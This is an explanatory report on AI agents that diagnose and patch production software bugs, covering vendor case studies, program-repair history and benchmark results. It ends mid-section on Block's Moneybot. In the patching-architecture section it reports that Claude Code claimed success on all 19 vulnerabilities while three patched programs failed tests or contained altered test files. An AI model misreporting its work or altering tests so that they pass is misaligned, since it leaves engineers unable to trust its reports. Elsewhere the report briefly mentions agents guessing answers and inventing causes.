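# Automatic repair of production software bugs by AI agents

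## What automatic repair of production bugs involves

Automatic repair of production bugs means using software to find and fix defects in other software that people already rely on. Production is the live system, as opposed to the test and staging copies where programmers try out changes. In current products, the repair is done by an AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing tools such as code search, file editing and test runs, and reading their results before taking the next step. It can start from an error in production and finish with a change to the code. Some products then deploy that change before anyone has read it.

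### One error, from alert to fix

Sentry, a company that collects and analyses errors from its customers' software, had an outage on 21 February 2026. Dubey gives the engineers' account in *Seer fixes Seer*. Sentry attaches a short AI-written summary to each new error, and during the outage 80 to 90 percent of requests for these summaries were failing in its European deployment. Engineers learned of the problem from an ordinary alert, a rule that notifies them when a measurement crosses a limit. More than 40,000 error reports came in.

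Error reports are part of a system's telemetry, the records it emits as it runs, which also include logs, metrics, and traces that follow a single request from one service to the next. Many error reports include a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress at the moment of failure. A stack trace shows where the program failed, but the root cause, meaning the defect or change that produced the failure, may be elsewhere, as it was here. The program was failing because it had no region (a group of Google data centres) left to which it could send its language-model requests, and the error did not show why the regions had run out.

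Sentry sells a debugging agent, Seer, and its engineers used it to diagnose their own outage. According to Sentry's documentation, Seer can draw on error messages, stack traces, logs and traces. Sentry's product page, *Seer Autofix*, describes the agent as tracing backward through this material until it reaches the line that started the problem. Within seconds, Dubey writes, Seer had established that failed summaries made up most of the errors, that spam detection and automatic fixing were also affected, and that more than 99 percent of the failures were in the European deployment. It also reconstructed the chain of events, which began when Google's model became intermittently unavailable in parts of Europe. Sentry's code was written to stop using a region for a while after six failures within a short window, so that users would not have to wait for slow errors. The region where Sentry paid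 for reserved capacity was still answering most requests, but six failures happened to fall close together and the code dropped it. The traffic moved to regions with no reserved capacity and overloaded them, and the code dropped those as well.

The agent's analysis stopped one step short of the root cause. An engineer had to point out that the program should never drop a region with reserved capacity. The code for the American deployment contained an exception to prevent this, but nobody had added one for Europe. The patch (a code change meant to fix a bug) was six lines long. Failure rates returned to normal within minutes of Sentry putting it into production.

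Most teams follow a set procedure between writing a patch and deploying it. The author opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main code. This starts continuous integration, a service that builds the program with the change and runs the test suite, the project's automatic checks on the program's behaviour. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main code, and users receive it in the next release.

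Agents can now do most of those steps too. A user of a spreadsheet product made by the finance company Ramp uploaded a file with an unusual type of embedded image, which the existing code could not handle. The error triggered a monitor, and moments later an agent notified the engineers and had a fix ready. Ramp's agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the development environment, where they reproduce each failure before proposing a change. Ramp says the system caught 40 real bugs in its first week. Engineers still review every change before it is merged.

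### Three meanings of self-healing

The industry calls this self-healing software. Sentry's *Signal* uses the term for systems that detect a failure, find its cause and write the fix. Engineers also use it for remedies that leave the code unchanged, and the difference affects what can go wrong afterwards.

Operational remedies include restarting a crashed process, adding machines when load is high, and rolling back, which means returning the system to the version that ran before the latest change. They are quick and need no understanding of the bug. A restart leaves the defect in place, though, and a rollback helps only if some recent version was free of it. Sentry's outage would have resisted both of the heavier remedies. The faulty rule had sat in the code for months, so there was no recent release to undo, and extra capacity would have done little for a program that was refusing to use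 what it had. (Sentry was using about 12 percent of its reserved capacity at the time.)

Changing the source code removes the defect itself if the change is correct, but it takes longer, and the fault usually stays live in the meantime. In *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, Suresh (2026) describes a pipeline at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, that always leaves the broken release running while an agent prepares a pull request. Suresh would prefer the system to choose between rolling back and patching. A severe spike in errors with an uncertain cause might call for an immediate rollback, while a bug with a well-established cause and an obvious fix is better patched.

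A repair can also change the state of a running program, meaning the values in its memory or the data it works on, without changing its source code. In Sentry's case, this might have meant deleting the reserved region from the live list of blocked regions. Service would have recovered until the next six failures put the region back on the list. One example from *Signal* is a borderline case of this kind of repair. A new release at Factory, a company that sells coding agents, ran a database query that needed a missing index (a lookup structure kept alongside the data). The error message specified the index, and Factory's incident agent created it within minutes.

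From here on, this report mainly covers source-code repair. An agent can do the most lasting good with this form of repair, but its mistakes also become a permanent part of the program.

### Four levels of autonomy

Systems that repair source code differ in how far they go before a person has to act.

1. The system suggests a diagnosis, perhaps with an outline of a fix, and a person takes it from there. Seer played this part in the February outage.
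2. The system writes the patch and opens a pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that together take an alert to this point without routine human help. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar arrangement for crashes in its own product and, Sentry reports, merges nothing automatically.
3. The system merges the patch once automated checks have passed. McNicol, in *Agentic Self-Healing in Production*, presents a pipeline of this type from a five-person company. Disagreement between its reviewers flags the change for human attention; otherwise the pipeline can merge by itself.
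4. The system deploys the patch to production by itself, as Replit's monitoring agent does when the owner of an app turns on automatic publishing, according to Cortright (2026), in *Replit Monitoring Agent*.

A product's level of autonomy often depends on how its owner configures it. According to Mindru's *From 57 bugs to 1, thanks to Seer*, Seer can be set to stop after finding the root cause, planning a fix, or drafting a pull request. Replit likewise lets the owner configure automatic fixing and automatic republishing.

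The levels also overlap in practice. Many teams release every merged change automatically, so for them automatic merging is already automatic deployment. Human review can also be very light. Mindru, an independent developer writing as a guest on Sentry's blog, was in a dentist's waiting room when he received a pull request on his phone and had no idea where it came from. The fix looked reasonable, it included an updated test, and all the automatic checks had passed, so he merged it, "against my better judgment". A colleague had connected Seer to a coding agent a few days before. Mindru normally merges small fixes if the checks have passed. This process nominally belongs to the second level, but the decision to merge depends mostly on the automatic checks.

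### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in this field had to distinguish early on between plausible patches, which pass the available tests, and correct patches, which remove the bug and break nothing else. How much a team can leave to automatic checks depends on this distinction.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the gap between passing a test and fixing a bug with a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever. One way to make that test pass is to delete nearly everything and have the program print its second number and stop. The patched program handles 0 and 55 correctly, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. A second test with those numbers would expose the bad patch, but only if someone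 had already written that test.

This is a particular concern with production bugs, because they have usually passed the test suite once already, so the tests are likely to be thin where the agent is working. Telemetry can also be misleading. Suppose an agent had responded to Sentry's outage by catching the error and returning an empty summary. The error reports would have stopped and the alert would have cleared, but users would still have had no summaries.

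A reviewer who knows what the code is for has a fair chance of spotting such a patch in a few minutes of reading. If nobody reads it, only the tests and any monitoring after release can catch the problem, and users run into whatever the tests missed. In Sentry's case, an engineer who knew how the system was set up supplied the decisive fact that one region was special because the company had paid for capacity there. An agent might have guessed this from the exception in the American code, but Seer did not.

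### From genetic search to language models

These products build on automated program repair, a research field older than language models. *Automated Programming and Program Repair*, a report by Le Goues, Pradel and colleagues on a 2024 research seminar, defines the field as a set of techniques for automatically correcting errors or vulnerabilities in programs. According to the report, a standing difficulty is that programs rarely have a formal specification of what they should do, so a repair tool has to infer the intended behaviour from whatever is available, such as tests, documentation and earlier versions.

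The method developed by Weimer and colleagues, which became known as GenProg, is the classic example of generate-and-validate repair. It produces many candidate changes, tests each one, and keeps those that pass. It needs the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and a set of passing tests that cover behaviour worth keeping.

- GenProg records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only in the failing test gets a weight of 1. One that also runs in a passing test gets a much smaller weight, typically 0.01, so the search concentrates on code that the bug exercises and normal operation does not.
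- It creates variants of the program by deleting a statement, swapping it for another, or inserting another after it, with equal probability. It never invents statements. Any new material comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program which forgets a check in one place probably performs it correctly somewhere else.
- It scores each variant by a weighted sum of the tests it passes, favours the high scorers as parents of the next generation, and mixes their changes with the original program.
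- It stops when a variant passes every test, then strips out any change that the tests do not require.

For the greatest-common-divisor program, the paper shows how such a search could find the correct fix, an instruction to exit after printing, along with a pointless subtraction that the last step removes. In the experiments, the method repaired ten C programs totalling 63,000 lines in under 200 seconds on average, a striking result for 2009. But GenProg is designed to stop at the first plausible patch, and it relies only on the tests to define what the program should do.

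Industry took up the approach about a decade later. In 2018, Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* announced a tool that proposed fixes for crashes in the company's Android apps. Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) presented the system in *SapFix* at a software engineering conference. For crashes that occurred very often, SapFix could undo all or part of the code change that introduced them. For more complex crashes, it tried templates drawn from engineers' past fixes, and if no template fitted, it made small changes to the crashing statement until something worked. It then checked whether each candidate patch compiled, whether the crash persisted and whether new crashes appeared.

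SapFix then sent the tested patches to an engineer. It could not deploy anything without an engineer's approval, which puts it at the second level of autonomy. It also had a narrower scope than today's products, since it worked mainly on crashes that Sapienz, Facebook's automated testing tool, had found before the code reached production. Engineers accepted some of its patches, and Facebook shipped them. To Facebook's knowledge, this was the first time machine-generated fixes, with end-to-end automated testing and repair, had entered a codebase of that size.

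Language models widened the range of possible patches because they can write code that appears nowhere else in the program and matches no template. They can also read comments, error messages and bug reports that describe what the software should do, which GenProg did not use. The early language-model tools still followed a fixed routine, with a set prompt or a set cycle of attempts and feedback. RepairAgent, which Islem Bouzenia, Premkumar Devanbu and Michael Pradel presented at the 2024 seminar, let the model choose at each point whether to gather more information, look for useful code or test a fix. It repaired 164 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, for about 14 cents each. Earlier techniques had not fixed 39 of them.

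Agents such as Ramp's now turn failures into tests, a job that GenProg left to people. But they still validate patches largely by running tests, and stronger models do not make a weak test suite stricter. Yuriy Brun, another speaker at the seminar, argued that weak specifications are what limits program repair. He contrasted repair with machine-written mathematical proofs, which a theorem prover can check for correctness. Most production software has no comparable way to determine whether a patch is correct.

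## Detecting errors, choosing which to attempt and finding the cause

A repair system must detect a failure, judge whether a code change could fix it, and find its cause before writing any code.

### From an alert to a single issue

An alert shows only that something has changed. At Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, a dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or an alarm with the wrong limits, as Somarouthu (2026) explains in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. Kiro's team has an agent investigate first. When an alarm fired at 2:33 one Sunday morning because responses were stalling partway through, the agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket in less than 14 minutes. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, so the on-call engineer only had to decide which to pursue. Letting an agent investigate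 carries little risk because the work is nearly all reading, and 96.9 percent of this agent's tool calls change nothing.

One defect can set off thousands of error events, so the system groups them into a single issue. LaunchDarkly, whose product lets companies switch software features on and off, does this with a key that ordinary code computes for each alert. The key combines the alert's source, the service, the environment, the name of the monitor, and the main error message with its variable parts removed. Two timeouts that differ only in an order number would get the same key. Deciding how much to remove is difficult. Agents investigate the same bug repeatedly if the key keeps too much detail, while too little detail makes two unrelated bugs look like one, so a fix for either can close the ticket for both.

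### Scoring an issue for fixability

Running an agent on every issue would be expensive. According to *Seer, Sentry's AI Debugger, is Generally Available* (Elser, 2025), Sentry's launch price was $1 for an attempted fix and $0.003 for a quick scan of an issue, so a team could scan more than 300 issues for the price of one attempt. Scanning lets the team concentrate on issues that a code change could plausibly fix, since an outage at an outside supplier can cause many errors even when the team's own code has no defect.

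Sentry uses a machine-learning model to estimate how easy each issue is to fix, and displays the result as a fixability score. According to Sentry's *Autofix* documentation, Seer starts automatically when an issue has at least ten events, occurred within the last 14 days, and has a high enough score. A higher score can also let Seer continue through more steps, up to a limit the owner sets. Sentry does not publish the threshold or the score's accuracy. The ten-event minimum filters out one-off glitches, but it also means an engineer has to start Seer manually for rare bugs, some of which may be serious.

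### A timeout with a distant cause

Sentry's *Your agent can't fix what it can't see* (July 2026) describes what happens after an issue passes this filter. The example is hypothetical, written by the vendor about a fictional company called Acme.

The issue, CHECKOUT-P1, is a timeout in a checkout service. In three hours it has generated 1,832 events and affected 340 users. Its fixability score is 86 percent, compared with 42 percent for another error in the list, about sending too many requests. The error report points to the function chargeCustomer in the payment code, where a charge exceeded its 30-second limit. An agent with only this information would probably raise the limit or make the program retry the charge.

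Seer's investigation goes further:

- The trace shows the checkout service waiting for the payment service, which is itself waiting for the inventory service to confirm that the goods are in stock.
- Measurements from the inventory service show that the stock query used to take about 200 milliseconds and now takes about 28 seconds. The slowdown began three hours ago.
- The recent commits (saved code changes) include a migration, a script that alters the structure of a database. It removed an index on product and warehouse, so the database now has to read the whole table for every stock check.

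The fix is to restore the index, which is in a different service and code repository from the error. Retrying in the payment code would only run the same slow query again. It could also do harm, since session recordings show people clicking "Pay" repeatedly and generating duplicate charge attempts. A longer time limit might have been worse in one respect, because it could have stopped the errors while customers still waited half a minute to pay.

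The evidence in this example is unusually clear. Every service involved emits traces, the slowdown starts with a release, and the migration is even named "drop_unused_indexes". The high fixability score correctly predicted that a code change would solve the problem, but not that the change belonged in another service. To trace the problem to that service, an agent has to read widely, including error messages and request data, which attackers can manipulate to influence the agent.

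### LaunchDarkly's three agents

Sentry's product runs the investigation as one continuous process. LaunchDarkly's engineers divided it among three agents, which they described in September 2026. A triage agent reads the alert, the logs and the state of recent deployments. If it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and actionable, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking tool. A validator then checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the matter to a person. An implementation agent makes the change only after approval, then opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

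LaunchDarkly runs triage and validation on a more expensive reasoning model. It runs implementation on a cheaper one because an approved plan already specifies which files to change. The validator is separate from the triage agent, so no agent approves its own diagnosis. But both use the same class of model, so the validator may miss some of the same errors as the triage agent.

Most of the problems the team reports came from passing work between agents, and few came from the reasoning inside each agent. In the first version, the triage agent added an emoji to a Slack message to start the next agent. This worked in demonstrations, when an engineer added the emoji by hand, but often failed when the agent added it. The chain then stalled, with no record of where it had stopped and nothing to retry. The team replaced the emoji with the Jira ticket because the ticket keeps its status even when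 a step fails. Agents that worked well when an engineer ran them by hand could also be useless in the cloud, because they could not reach their tools there.

Without a safeguard, five alerts about one error would have led to five nearly identical plans and pull requests, so the agents now check the grouping key before opening a ticket, at validation, and before opening a pull request. The team also had to distinguish between reasons for closing a ticket. If a person has declined a fix, the system should not propose it again, but if a fix has shipped and the error has returned, someone needs to be told. Tickets that an agent could not finish get a separate "Waiting" status, because filing them with the declined ones would have suppressed later alerts about bugs that nobody had looked at.

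The account is useful evidence about what breaks when engineers build such a system, but it gives no figures for how often the validator rejects a plan or how often the diagnosis is right.

### Fixed rules for familiar failures

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending known failures to fixed rules and keeping language models for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. The paper offers no measurements to support this design, but the reasoning is sound. If a certificate expires every year and the fix is always to renew it, a rule can recognise the error and renew the certificate. The rule will do the same thing every time at almost no cost, and engineers can inspect and test it before it runs. A language model might reach the same answer, but it would be slower and might do something different next time.

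Rules are safe only where the symptom reliably identifies the cause. A rule that restarted the payment service after a burst of timeouts would have matched CHECKOUT-P1 but done nothing to fix it. Eshun and colleagues note that the visible symptom is usually several steps away from the root cause. Unfamiliar failures therefore have to be traced back from symptom to cause, and this is the task worth giving to a model.

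### How often agents find the cause

To measure how well an agent finds the cause of an incident, researchers need to know the cause already. They therefore usually introduce a fault into a test system and compare the agent's answer with it.

OpenRCA, a benchmark released in 2025, gives an agent roughly 2 gigabytes of telemetry from a 30-minute window. Depending on the case, the agent must name the component that failed, the reason, the time the fault began, or a combination of these. When the benchmark appeared, its creators' own agent solved about 11 percent of cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page now lists a much higher score for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model listed there. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that also records the path by which each fault spread.

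Other benchmarks are closer to an engineer's working conditions. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses saved snapshots of incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, gives agents the telemetry and source code of an online shop made up of 19 services. Sometimes the only description of the problem is a report that users are having trouble. Several of these researchers work for Traversal, which sells incident diagnosis. *SREGym*, by Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), puts agents in a running system and adds harmless disturbances as distractions.

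Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page carries newer scores than the May launch, and the table uses those.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, 335 cases | Every requested detail is right | 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 (LLM Stats) |
| OpenRCA 2.0, 500 cases | The exact set of root causes | 20.7% on average across 11 models |
| ITBench-AA, 59 cases | All root causes named; each false one lowers the score | 56.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 |
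| ORCA-bench, 1,079 cases | Every root cause named | 25.3% for the best model at medium difficulty; 10% on vague reports |
| SREGym, 90 cases | A score of 7/9 on a checklist | 38.1% to 72.6%, depending on agent and model |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because each benchmark has its own incidents and its own definition of success. The definition alone makes a large difference. On OpenRCA 2.0, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, more than three times as often as they recovered the exact set of causes. They connected a correct service to the symptom by a path that had really occurred in only 61.5 percent of cases. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) notes that an agent can earn full credit for a correct answer without having collected the evidence for it. Without that evidence, a reviewer has little basis for deciding whether to believe the answer. *Incident-Arena*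 (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on Cloud-OpsBench reached 76 percent accuracy but assembled a complete chain of evidence only 38 percent of the time.

Scores are also rising. The best ITBench-AA score, which was 47 percent in May 2026, gained about nine points in six months. Newer models have since overtaken some of those in the table, so the older entries probably understate what agents can now do.

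Knowledge of the particular system seems to matter at least as much as a careful method. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave every version of their agent the same pre-extracted evidence from OpenRCA and changed only its instructions. They gave another agent the right answers and had it work out how the evidence led to each cause. They then turned its findings into rules about which measurements indicate which fault. On a second deployment of the same system, these rules raised the share of cases solved from 14.1 to 35.9 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for rules that a person had put together with an AI assistant. Removing a five-step investigation procedure from the instructions did no harm and may have helped.

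The rules depend on past incidents with known causes, and the second deployment had the same structure as the first, so the gain may not carry over to an unfamiliar system. But RCAFlow, another system that Gopal and Krishnan discuss, shows the same pattern. It solved between 34 and 47 percent of cases on OpenRCA's three datasets with a file of fault-handling rules, and between 10 and 16 percent without its knowledge base. Sentry's February outage also fits, since the missing information was a fact about reserved capacity that an engineer happened to know.

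### Sentry's 94.5 percent

In June 2025, Elser announced that Seer had analysed more than 38,000 issues since its beta and identified root causes with 94.5 percent accuracy. Anthropic, a model developer, gives the figure as 95 percent in an article about Sentry. Neither explains how Sentry measured it. Elser does not say how many of the issues anyone checked, who judged the answers, what counted as correct, or whether the figure includes issues that Seer failed to diagnose.

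The number is far above anything in the table, even though it comes from an earlier generation of models. Better engineering is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Easier problems probably explain much of it. Elser's examples of routine work for Seer are type errors and missing values, where the stack trace often leads straight to the faulty line, while the benchmarks concentrate on faults that spread between services. Clark and colleagues also found that agents did well on faults in application code and much worse on faults in other layers, such as hardware or the operating system, with end-to-end results differing by up to 40 percent. A lenient definition of "root cause" could explain more of the gap.

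So the claim may be true of the errors that Seer usually handles, but it is a poor guide to how Seer would perform on one like CHECKOUT-P1. It also does not imply that 94.5 percent of the resulting patches are good. Customers merge fewer than half of Seer's pull requests, although they can reject a patch for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

### How diagnoses go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a symptom as the cause. Gong and colleagues found that agents tended to focus on the most visible failure and did not trace it to its source. Sometimes the agent stops too soon. Gopal and Krishnan found that OpenRCA's agent settled on the first anomaly it detected, often without opening all the files. When several things had broken at once, agents in SREGym tended to explain only part of the failure.

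Longer investigations do not reliably improve diagnosis. On ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute this partly to agents that keep investigating and then list accompanying symptoms as additional causes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a study of six models, catalogues 16 common reasoning failures broadly of this kind. Stronger models may not remove them all. Gopal and Krishnan cite work by Kim and colleagues in which the main failures on OpenRCA occurred in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone did not resolve them.

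When telemetry is missing, agents lack the evidence that would identify the cause. Many websites compress their JavaScript before release, which leaves stack traces full of meaningless names unless the team also uploads a file that translates them back. At LaunchDarkly, alerts about failed browser tests omit the screenshots and traces that would explain the failures, so the agents stop and report insufficient evidence. Stopping is the right response, and Google has a formal policy of declining to attempt unpromising bugs. An agent that continues without enough evidence is likely to invent a cause. In ORCA-bench, the weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40 percent of investigations. Source code is also evidence, and removing it lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

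An agent can also act on a false alarm. Automated browser tests often fail because a page loaded slowly, and LaunchDarkly lists distinguishing these temporary timeouts from real defects as an unsolved problem. Patching a bug that does not exist adds the risk of a code change without any benefit. Benchmarks provide little evidence of how often this happens. Fu and colleagues compared 13 of them, including their own, and only ORCA-bench fully covered cases in which the right answer is to change nothing. Most of the others do not penalize an agent for always reporting a problem.

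Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which 39.5 to 62.0 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. In their own tests, agents had to repair live applications without damaging protected data, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the fault. The best agent succeeded 64.3 percent of the time.

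## Reproducing the failure and writing the patch

An agent can test its diagnosis by reproducing the failure in a safe copy of the system, changing the code, and repeating the steps that caused the failure.

### The repair loop

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano et al., 2026) describes the loop in Passerine, Google's internal repair system. The agent starts with a bug report, instructions and five tools, which let it search the code, view a file, edit a file, run chosen tests, or finish. At each step, the model reads the history, writes a short note explaining what it plans to do and why, and calls one tool. The system then adds the tool's output to the history.

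Suppose a bug report describes an export that crashes for customers with no postal address. The agent might search for the export function, open the file, add a check for the missing address and run the tests. If the program no longer compiles, the compiler's message usually identifies the faulty line, and the agent can correct it. If the export now crashes somewhere else, the agent may have to reconsider its diagnosis.

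The loop needs a limit because an agent can pursue a mistaken idea indefinitely. Google's experiments allowed 25 steps, and one of the most common failures was an agent using all 25 on a wrong explanation. Google also runs the agent several times on each bug (20 times in the experiments) and filters the resulting patches before an engineer sees any.

### Fixed steps or a free hand

A system's designers can prescribe the order of these steps or leave it to the model. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 security vulnerabilities in large Java projects. The vulnerabilities came from a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

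- In the fixed workflow, ordinary code controls the sequence. It finds suspicious functions, asks the model for a patch, applies it and tests it. If the patch fails, the code adds the results to the prompt and tries again.
- The single agent decides for itself when to search, edit or test, using tools made for patching.
- The multi-agent system gives separate agents the jobs of gathering code, finding the root cause, planning the change, writing it, validating it and analysing failures.
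- Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, can run any command its permissions allow, including scripts that it writes along the way.

| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code, the agent with the most freedom, did best. Dividing the work among specialists gave no consistent advantage, since the multi-agent system was the best of the three purpose-built designs with one model and the worst with the other. When all four designs fixed the same bug in PDFBox, a PDF library, using Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code used about 133,000 tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), compared with about 60,000 for the multi-agent system and 39,000 for each of the other two.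 The fixed workflow was the slowest, taking nearly 14 minutes, while the others took six or less. Xu and colleagues partly attribute such differences to the time spent building and testing the software.

Claude Code also reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities. When Xu and colleagues ran the full test suites themselves, they found that three of its patched programs either failed tests or contained altered test files. One failure was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The faulty code counted the colons in a server address, but it started each search from the beginning, so it kept finding the same colon and looped forever. Claude Code treated its change as sufficient without trying every input known to trigger the bug. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 fixed the bug by starting each search just after the previous colon.

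With only 19 vulnerabilities, a lead of three is not much evidence. The agents also had a big advantage over an agent working from a production alert, because somebody had already reproduced the bug. They received an input that crashed the program and the commit that had introduced the fault.

Fixed steps seem to help most when the agent has to reproduce the failure itself. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) followed five agents through 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The agents with a fixed workflow always wrote a reproduction test, which fails because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Most of the agents that chose their own steps sometimes skipped this test. SWE-Agent, which chooses its own steps, produced patches that passed its own test but failed the official ones in 17 to 26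 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 5 percent for Agentless, which has a fixed workflow. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore freely but use ordinary code to prevent it from finishing until it has run the required tests.

### Why a reproduction test matters

The existing tests usually missed the bug, so they would pass even after a patch that did nothing. A reproduction test gives the agent a check that fails while the bug is present and should pass once it is fixed. If the team keeps the test, it will also catch any later change that brings the bug back.

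Bug reports seldom include a test that reproduces the bug. At Google, developers normally write it alongside the fix, because they need to understand the cause first. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) built BRT Agent to write the test from the report. They compared it with LIBRO, an earlier method that asks a language model for many candidate tests but does not let it run and revise them. BRT Agent can run a test, read the output and edit the test, for up to 25 steps. It can edit only test files, and it cannot finish until it has run at least one test.

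The researchers tried both methods on 80 bugs that Google employees had reported and fixed. They called a test plausible if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developer's fix. BRT Agent produced a plausible test for 28 percent of the bugs and LIBRO for 10 percent, even though LIBRO had 50 attempts at each bug and BRT Agent had 20. LIBRO's main problem was tests that did not build, which it had no way to repair.

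BRT Agent wrote at least one failing test for 85 percent of the bugs, but only about a third of those bugs got a test that also passed on the developer's fix, a sign that it had failed for the right reason. Both methods received the files that the developer later changed, whereas in practice an agent would have to find those files first.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the plausible tests to Passerine to see whether they helped it write patches. For the 23 bugs with a plausible test from BRT Agent, Passerine produced plausible fixes for 17 with the tests and 13 without them, an increase of about 30 percent. Passerine fixed six bugs only with a test and two only without one. The increase is an upper limit, because the researchers used the developers' fixes to identify the tests that worked. A new bug has no such fix yet, so some of the tests given to the repair agent would be wrong.

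### How often agents reproduce the bug

Other early results were also modest. In Ceka and colleagues' study, Agentless and SWE-Agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. They wrote tests that triggered the reported bug in 41 to 57 percent of cases, which the paper rounds to about 40 percent.

Newer models do better, even by a stricter standard. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) counted a success only if at least one test failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix, and no other test failed after that fix. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 65 percent of 340 issues in eight programming languages. Its success rate was 82.5 percent in Python but 52.5 percent in C++, so results from Python alone can overstate performance. Small models can also do well. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli,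 Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenHands agent with GPT-5-mini reached 62.4 percent on a Python benchmark.

The most common remaining problem is a test that fails for an unrelated reason. In Kusama and colleagues' study, Opus 5 wrote a failing test for 89 percent of the issues, but the share with a failing test that passed once the bug was fixed was 10 percentage points lower. For ripgrep, a text-search tool, an agent wrote a test that checked for line numbers without turning on the option that prints them, so the test failed with or without the bug. Agents also miss conditions that the report leaves out. A report about Day.js, a date library, gave an input date and the expected result, but the bug appeared only if the test also held the current time constant and enabled certain plugins. Sometimes an agent spoils a good test. In the web framework Express, an agent rewrote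 a test to satisfy the project's style rules, and the new version no longer triggered the bug.

A diagnosis makes reproduction easier. When Ceka and colleagues gave Agentless a list of the files, functions and lines most likely to be involved, the number of successful tests rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500 attempts. Agentless also produced at least one working test for seven issues that it had previously failed to reproduce in 30 attempts each. The agents in *ReProAgent* (2026) locate the bug, analyse its cause and plan what the test should check before they write it. Better diagnosis cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, though. In another experiment by Ceka and colleagues, 11 of 50 issues could not be reproduced in any setting, which they attribute to vague descriptions.

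### When one agent writes both the test and the patch

If the same agent writes the test and the patch, it may misunderstand the expected behaviour, write a test for the wrong behaviour, and then write a patch that passes it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that using tests during repair makes it harder to separate the search for a patch from the independent check on it.

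Cheng and colleagues measured how useful such a test is on 120 Google bugs. About 18 percent of patches were plausible overall, but that rose to 44 percent among patches whose accompanying test failed on the old code and passed on the new. These patches were therefore more than twice as likely to be worth an engineer's time, though most were still wrong.

The researchers also tried telling the agent to write the test first or the patch first. Writing the test first raised the figure from 44 to 48 percent. When the agent could choose the order, it usually edited the program before the tests. It still produced both a plausible test and a plausible fix for the most bugs when it could choose, so there is little reason to impose an order. A more basic problem was that agents often treated the test as a temporary file and deleted it before finishing.

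Another option is to have a separate agent write the test before it has any contact with the agent editing the code, as *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) proposes. This stops the patch from shaping the first version of the test, although both agents may still misread the same bug report.

A test that reproduces a bug can still reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected many correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 issues, after excluding issues that were easy to reproduce. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced 59 percent of the issues, but on average they accepted only half of the correct patches. For an issue in Caddy, a web server, the model's test required an error message when a certain setting was empty. That requirement was not in the issue, and it made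 the test reject a correct patch.

### Block's repair system for Moneybot

All these tests assume that a bug appears on every run or never. Many production bugs are intermittent, so a single clean run proves little. In August 2026, Block's *Autohealing Moneybot* described a repair system designed to handle this problem. Moneybot is the AI financial assistant in Cash App, Block's payment service. A language model writes its answers, so the same question can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next.

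One customer asked about wire transfers and then asked whether their account was personal or business. Moneybot replied that it was personal without looking it up. Sometimes it checked or admitted that it could not see the answer, and sometimes it guessed.

The system handles a ticket like this in stages, each with its own agent:

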